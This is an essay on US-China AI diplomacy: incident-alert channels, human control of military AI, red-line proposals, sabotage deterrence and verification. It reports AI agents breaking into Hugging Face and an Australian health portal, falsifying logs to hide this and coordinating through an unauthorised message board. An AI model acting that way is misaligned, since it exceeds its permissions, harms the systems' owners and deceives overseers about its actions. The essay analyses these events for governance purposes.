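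EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. This matters more for AI than it did for the presidential telephone, because a president knows whom he is calling and why. A technician who finds that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network needs to know whether this counts as an incident and which office in the other country to contact.

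Specialists disagree about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished AI research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

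### Who would have to tell whom

Three incidents reported in 2026 show how important these definitions are. An AI agent here means a program that carries out tasks on computers and networks without step-by-step human direction.

| Incident | Model | Who suffered the breach | What an alert would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide it | American (OpenAI) | A company based in the United States | OpenAI tells Washington, which decides whether Beijing needs to know |
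| An agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data | American (OpenAI) | Australia | OpenAI or Washington tells Australia, outside the new channel |
| Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic | Chinese | The Chinese owners of the data | Anthropic tells Washington, which tells Beijing |

Washington should have told Beijing about the Hugging Face incident under Triolo's standard, because the agents got into an American site without permission. Chan's standard probably would not have required it, since nobody has described serious physical or economic harm. Chinese developers would have had some reason to want the news. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the models on Hugging Face that adapt another model start from a Chinese one.

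The falsified logs raise a problem that the older crisis lines did not have, because an agent that hides its actions may keep even its own developer from learning that there is anything to report. In 2001, both governments knew within hours that two aircraft had collided.

The developer might also keep quiet. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Some states have passed such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. Under an agreement with the White House, the companies are supposed to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting them and does not require the companies to notify a regulator. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report breaches but has no power to enforce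 them. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China's government can demand anything from its companies, but several agencies share supervision of them. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a version of the same article, adds that some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private institutes that have no right to inspect a company's most advanced models or internal logs. An official who received an American alert might therefore have to ask several ministries to find out what had happened, and by then the leaders would also want to approve the answer.

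Under Bessent's formula, as reported by EconoTimes, each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a warning would be easy to believe, because a government that reports a failure by one of its own companies embarrasses itself and helps its rival, so it is unlikely to invent one. But embarrassment also gives a government a strong reason to say nothing. The rule would probably produce honest but rare alerts, and the other side could not take the lack of an alert as a sign that all was well.

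The Kimi incident does not fit the formula. The model was Chinese, but the data went to an American company, which was better placed than Beijing to notice. Washington would have had to warn China about a Chinese model, and such a warning is much easier to distrust. Bessent told Axios, as Brown reports, that many Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and had no guardrails. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the Americans wanted to discredit their competitors.

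Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks that Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American laboratories to pace their development, the state newspaper China Daily called the appeal a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer also thinks that Beijing might withhold information after a major security incident in China, as it did with COVID-19.

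Bessent is more hopeful and says the Kimi incident made Chinese leaders realise how powerful the technology is. In public, Beijing has been friendly to the project. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, but insisted that the United Nations should have the central role. Schaefer's assessment has more precedent behind it, but the military lines may be a poor guide. Beijing objected to them partly because they made American patrols safer. An alert about a runaway agent protects China too, much as the 2024 warning about Moscow was meant to protect Russians.

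The channel is unusual in being tied to trade talks. Bessent and He are also their governments' chief trade negotiators, and China's commerce ministry says they set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. China has often suspended military talks during political quarrels, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt this dialogue. That has not happened yet. The American government tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China on 16 November, but Trump and Xi still met three days later.

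### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the agreement: that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

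The broader promise would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets in the middle of a battle, but the narrower one might not. Bessent did not say what counts as major. He also did not say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a gap that Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Even a human who approves every strike may not be in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits.

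No written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent said, but it would be equally consistent if nobody had mentioned the armed forces. Volný found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either.

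The understanding has the authority of two presidents but reached the public through one side's finance minister, who presented it as a major achievement of the trip. China could easily disown his version by pointing to its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement covered far less, but what would violate it is much clearer.

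As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI dialogue met again in November, as both had said it would. Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a session of the dialogue. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would work out there how to warn each other. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper АиФ. Until the governments name the people who will send and receive alerts, a warning about AI will probably have to pass directly between senior officials such as Bessent and He.

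## AI red lines: scientists, companies and governments as messengers

The AI incident channel would let Washington and Beijing report accidents after they happen. Scientists, company executives and some officials also want governments to agree beforehand on what AI must never do. They call these limits red lines, a term people use for two kinds of message.

A red line can be a limit that everyone should respect, such as a ban on AI systems that help people make biological weapons. Whoever proposes such a limit is alerting others that crossing it would do great harm, and asking for rules against it. A red line can also be one state's threat to act if another crosses a limit, like the threat China sent through Panikkar in 1950. An expert with no official position can give a good alert, but only a government can credibly threaten another state.

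### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced a statement in Beijing with 24 signers. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, also signed, as did British government officials and staff of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and ByteDance. The serving officials brought the meeting close to Track 1.5. But the statement contained no binding requirements, so neither the companies nor the British government had promised anything.

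The left and middle columns below summarise the five limits in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The right column lists questions the wording leaves open.

| Subject | No AI system should | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether one general approval covers many later improvements |
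| Power | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | What counts as undue |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

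The signers wanted governments to register the largest AI models and training runs, and to make each country's access to world markets depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, specified that developers should prove this to their own country's authorities.

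On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Saying so in a private meeting did not commit them to anything. Two weeks later a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke about the dangers of AI at a high-level forum but announced no new position.

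The American and Chinese governments did accept one limit, in Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but it was not one of the five Beijing limits. Jake Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Officials had therefore begun work on it months before the scientists met in Beijing, though the scientists may still have helped.

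### The Global Call

A much larger group published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signers, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign now lists more than 300, including former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Robert Trager, who developed the models of private threats discussed in earlier sections.

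The campaign's signers include 11 former heads of state and ministers, who have prestige and contacts but can no longer commit their countries. A few signers held elected office, including two members of the European Parliament and a California state senator, but they could not conclude a treaty either.

The signers asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Unlike the Beijing signers, they did not endorse specific limits. The organisers, the civil-society groups CeSIA and The Future Society, gave examples and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also meant a government could welcome the idea without learning what it would have to give up.

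The organisers hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped the General Assembly or a group of willing states would open negotiations by the end of the year. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and say the same six dangers came up in every one, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. This is weak evidence that governments agree, because people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them already, and a diplomat's attendance does not commit their government to anything.

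The campaign's end-of-2026 deadline is close. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) shows that he was already aiming for a later date than the campaign.

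### Better messengers, the same American answer

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in the week the Global Call appeared that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

A year later the same idea came from people with much higher standing. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, took up the call in early September. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. Bengio now spoke both as a distinguished scientist and as co-chair of a scientific panel that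 the General Assembly had created. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also addressed the Council. Amodei told it that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

The speakers also had new evidence in the July attack on Delangue's company, which OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

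Kratsios answered much as he had in 2025. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" and recommending that each country make its own rules. Higher-ranking messengers and a real incident had not changed the American position on global governance. The comparison is uncontrolled, but it suggests that the messengers' standing was not the main obstacle. Kratsios objected to the remedy, and he could have believed everything the speakers said about the danger while still wanting Congress, rather than an international body, to deal with it.

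Other governments were more receptive. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said public safety could not be left to technology companies, and that his French counterpart called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms.

The warnings, or the technology itself, had at least attracted attention. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. By the standard Meyer and colleagues apply to warnings about war, this attention is a partial success, though it came without an agreement.

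### The proposal to threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a red line backed by a threat. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines MAIM as a regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

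The argument is that a state rushing to build AI far more capable than people might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, in which case it could dominate the others. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. If every state expects its rivals to do so, none should try to race ahead. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, Hendrycks said, "We want to develop our ability to do cyber attacks", meaning attacks on data centres that would deter rivals.

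For this to work, governments would need to tell each other where the red lines are and what steps would follow a breach, which Hendrycks and his colleagues call an "escalation ladder". They would also need to let rivals see enough of their large computing sites to avoid mistakes. The plan includes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

A simple model shows why mistakes matter so much. Suppose a state gains 1 unit if it achieves dominance and loses 1 if a rival sabotages its project. If it respects the limit and nobody attacks it, it gains and loses nothing. The rival detects 60% of real breaches in time, but it also mistakes permitted work for a breach with probability *f*. Whenever it thinks it has seen a breach, it carries out its threat with probability *r*. Racing is then worth 1 − 1.2*r* on average, and complying is worth −*fr*. The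 threat deters only if

*r* > 1 / (1.2 − *f*)

| How often the rival mistakes permitted work for a breach | How likely it must be to carry out its threat |
|---|---|
| Never | More than 83% |
| 10% of the time | More than 91% |
| 20% of the time or more | Even certain retaliation does not deter |

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that expects sabotage even when it complies has less reason to comply. Better detection would reduce false alarms, but vague red lines would increase them. The model is biased in favor of the proposal because it omits the risk that the target will retaliate, which should make the rival less willing to carry out its threat.

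Several critics of Cold War comparisons raise difficulties that apply to the proposal, though not all of them were writing about it. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, argues that nuclear deterrence became stable because the same rivals faced each other repeatedly, whereas AI has changed greatly within a few months. Kluth thinks the race is closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equal and vulnerable. A state that hopes for a lasting AI monopoly may accept neither. Daley also warns that it is too late to discover a forbidden project once the developer has trained and copied the model, because sabotage would destroy some computers but might miss the copies.

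Trager's work on threats suggests another problem, which is that a state that believes a threat may prepare for it. Applying this to AI is an inference, but a state threatened with sabotage could hide its data centres, spread them across several countries or strengthen their defences. Its rival would then find sabotage harder than if it had made no threat.

### Whether any government has made this threat

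No government is widely known to have officially threatened to sabotage another state's AI projects if they cross a stated limit. One could have done so in secret, just as the United States privately told Russia in 2022 how it would respond to a nuclear attack.

Fu Cong came closest to such a threat at the Security Council meeting of September 2026, but his speech was an official complaint and, as reported, named no limit or consequence. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly and said that dividing countries into rival technology blocs put global security "in serious jeopardy".

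The American government has described its aims in terms that resemble the bid for dominance Hendrycks and his colleagues had in mind. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, cites an executive order that describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the urgency of the task to that of the Manhattan Project. On 13 September 2026 Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Less than two weeks later Xi visited him in Washington, and they agreed to set up the incident channel. Beijing may not have taken the language literally, may have expected to gain more from cooperation than from a threat, or may have been planning sabotage that it did not wish to announce.

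Without an official threat, the proposal is only three private citizens' forecast of how states might behave. But Schmidt had chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, and Hendrycks said "we" when he talked about attacking data centres. A Chinese official could mistake their plan for a hint from Washington. This inference is based on the confusion over Feklisov and Scali in 1962, when each government thought the other might have authorised ideas that came out of two private conversations.

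### Scientists

The scientists who signed the Beijing statement and the Global Call understand the technology, and many work in competing countries. This mix could help if Kydd is right that a mediator is more believable when he favours the side he is addressing, although nobody has tested this on AI. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean with influence in policy circles, may therefore be more convincing than Bengio in Beijing and less convincing in Western capitals.

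Kydd's model also suggests a weakness of scientists as messengers. A government might think that a scientist devoted to preventing catastrophe would raise the alarm whatever the evidence, just as a mediator who wants only peace would. Scientists can answer this doubt better than most envoys because they can publish experiments that others can repeat.

The growing number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Xue signed both documents. By analogy with the arithmetic in the section on Vietnam, several messengers with the same evidence add little to what one has said. Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Sullivan notes that some see it as a normal technology whose full adoption will take decades, while others expect explosive improvement within a few years. A government that dislikes one forecast can therefore usually find a respectable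 expert who offers another.

Sullivan values unofficial talks but thinks they cannot replace direct contact between governments. The history of the nuclear statement supports his view, since officials spent over a year on a principle that almost nobody disputes.

### Companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, comparable to that of its employees, and asked competitors to do the same. According to Common Dreams, Altman agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg distanced his company from the idea.

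Few outsiders know as much about AI systems as the companies that build them. Executives who call their own products dangerous also seem to be speaking against their interest, which usually makes a source more persuasive. But slowing down might serve their interest. If every company slows down, the leader keeps its lead and may save money, and smaller competitors may struggle to comply with new rules. A company that calls for everyone to slow down also gives up little until the others agree.

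Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious danger. He expects a leading company to call for a general slowdown 80% of the time if the danger is real and 50% of the time if it is not. The call should then raise his estimate only to 29%. Suppose he also expects the company to slow down alone 30% of the time if the danger is real and 3% of the time if it is not. Seeing it do so should raise his estimate from 20% to 71%. Slowing down alone is much better evidence of danger than calling for a general slowdown, though companies do it much less often.

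Anthropic's critics have focused on this difference. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they did not all object for the same reason.

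Anthropic can point to its offer to auditors, which would let outsiders check some of what it says. It can also argue that a company that stops alone leaves frontier development to less careful competitors, though almost any company that wants to keep racing could use that excuse. The critics have interests too. The Global Call lists Hendrycks, the centre's director, as an adviser to Musk's company xAI, which competes with Anthropic. In any case, inconsistency is a better reason to distrust Anthropic's promises than its warnings, because a company can be right about a danger and still contribute to it.

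On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. Their positions suggest that both men expected the legal question but disagreed on how to handle it.

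The lawsuit supports the suspicion that a slowdown would benefit the sellers at their customers' expense. But if executives knew that calling for a slowdown might bring a lawsuit, their calls were slightly riskier than they first appeared, and so slightly more believable.

OpenAI's own accidents also complicated its warning. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His company's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. These incidents made the danger more plausible, but they also gave people reason to doubt OpenAI's competence.

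Washington and Beijing distrusted the companies for opposite reasons. Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Vance called companies' requests for government regulation a Trojan horse, although the Global Call's organisers list him as a supporter of binding international guardrails. The Chinese state press saw an American company seeking profit.

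Kratsios rejected international control of AI a year before Amodei's essay. By analogy with the American reaction to Panikkar, this timing suggests that the administration's distrust of the companies was not the original reason for its policy, though it may have made the policy easier to defend.

### Officials

An official can commit his government, but foreigners must decide which official to believe and how long the commitment will last. In March 2024 the United States introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored. The Assembly unanimously adopted the resolution, which included provisions on testing and sharing information about risks. It was not binding, and eighteen months later a new US administration was rejecting global governance of AI.

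Messages can also conflict within one administration. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". A few days later he agreed on a channel for reporting AI failures. The two positions are compatible, since a president can want to hear about a runaway agent without believing that AI could destroy humanity, but a Chinese official might still wonder how seriously Washington would take an alert. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the ability to audit AI models and said in the same speech that France intended to join the race to build them.

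The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was more informative because China accepted a small diplomatic drawback in making it. Sullivan recalls that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and that bilateral talks with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. A government with no interest in the principle would probably have avoided this. This interpretation is inferred from the theory of costly signals. Sullivan concludes only that the two countries can manage risks while competing.

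### Making AI promises costly

CSET applied that theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which sets out the four kinds of costly signal described in the first section. It contains case studies of military AI, AI that embeds democratic values, and companies releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. CSET recognised that companies may understand costs differently from governments, and that a signal can have costs its sender did not intend. For example, American statements about democratic AI could alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. CSET suggested rehearsing such signals with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other interprets them.

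Events and research since then show that these signals are hard to make work. The table sorts later examples into three of CSET's categories, and this classification is an inference.

| Kind of signal | Later example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands with a public commitment | Anthropic's promise to pause on its own | The company dropped it in February 2026 |
| Installment costs, which fall due later | Permanent access for independent auditors | Observers have to wait to see whether the company keeps paying |
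| Reducible costs, which the sender may partly recover | AI models whose workings are easier to interpret | Experts do not yet accept the methods as conclusive, according to Fujimoto and Benz |

Anthropic also sent a signal with a clearer financial cost. According to the Global Call's organisers, the American defence department wanted the company in early 2026 to drop two limits from a $200 million contract, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on domestic mass surveillance, and it refused. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to keep the same limits. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would risk money for those two limits, but weaker evidence that it would stop developing a dangerous model, which could cost it much more.

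Daley mainly adds an explanation of why rivals may find it difficult to accept verification, which CSET treated as a possible costly signal. He considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Inspectors could check compliance using records from chips and data centres. But those records might reveal how a company trains its models or which sites do military work, so each government would limit what inspectors see. Domestic opponents could then cite the missing information to call the agreement unverifiable and demand stricter inspections, which would make spying easier and start the argument again.

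Washington and Moscow had a similar quarrel in 1963 while negotiating a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on each side's territory, and the Americans wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the treaty the two governments signed did not cover underground tests. Daley argues that no measurement could have settled the right number of inspections, because each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept. For AI, he proposes early joint experiments to find out what monitoring can detect and what secrets it would reveal.

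### Where the comparison with earlier crises fails

In 1950 both sides could tell whether American troops had crossed the 38th parallel. The Beijing limits are much harder to apply. After the attack on Hugging Face, two honest governments could disagree about whether there had been a breach at all. The agents acted without permission and falsified their logs, which could be read as crossing the limits on cyberattacks and deception. However, nobody has described a serious financial loss, and falsifying logs in one episode may not amount to consistently misleading designers. Someone could argue in response that the wording concerns what a system is *able* to do, so an agent capable of such an attack had crossed the line before it did any harm.

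Numerical thresholds are clearer but go out of date. Daley points out that better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and that some models gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training. A developer could therefore stay below an agreed limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent. Fujimoto and Benz draw a contrast with a Cold War missile treaty, under which inspectors could distinguish two missiles that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable test exists for a harmful AI system.

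Private companies also hold much of the evidence. When Washington warned its allies about Ukraine in 2021, they could look at satellite pictures of the Russian army themselves. Satellite pictures of a data centre cannot show what its models are learning or whether an agent has escaped. A government that doubts a company's warning has to ask that company for its logs and test results, and a government that hopes to warn a rival may first have to persuade one of its own companies to admit a failure. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so the same model could cross one company's red line and not another's. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires it to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but other companies define critical abilities differently.
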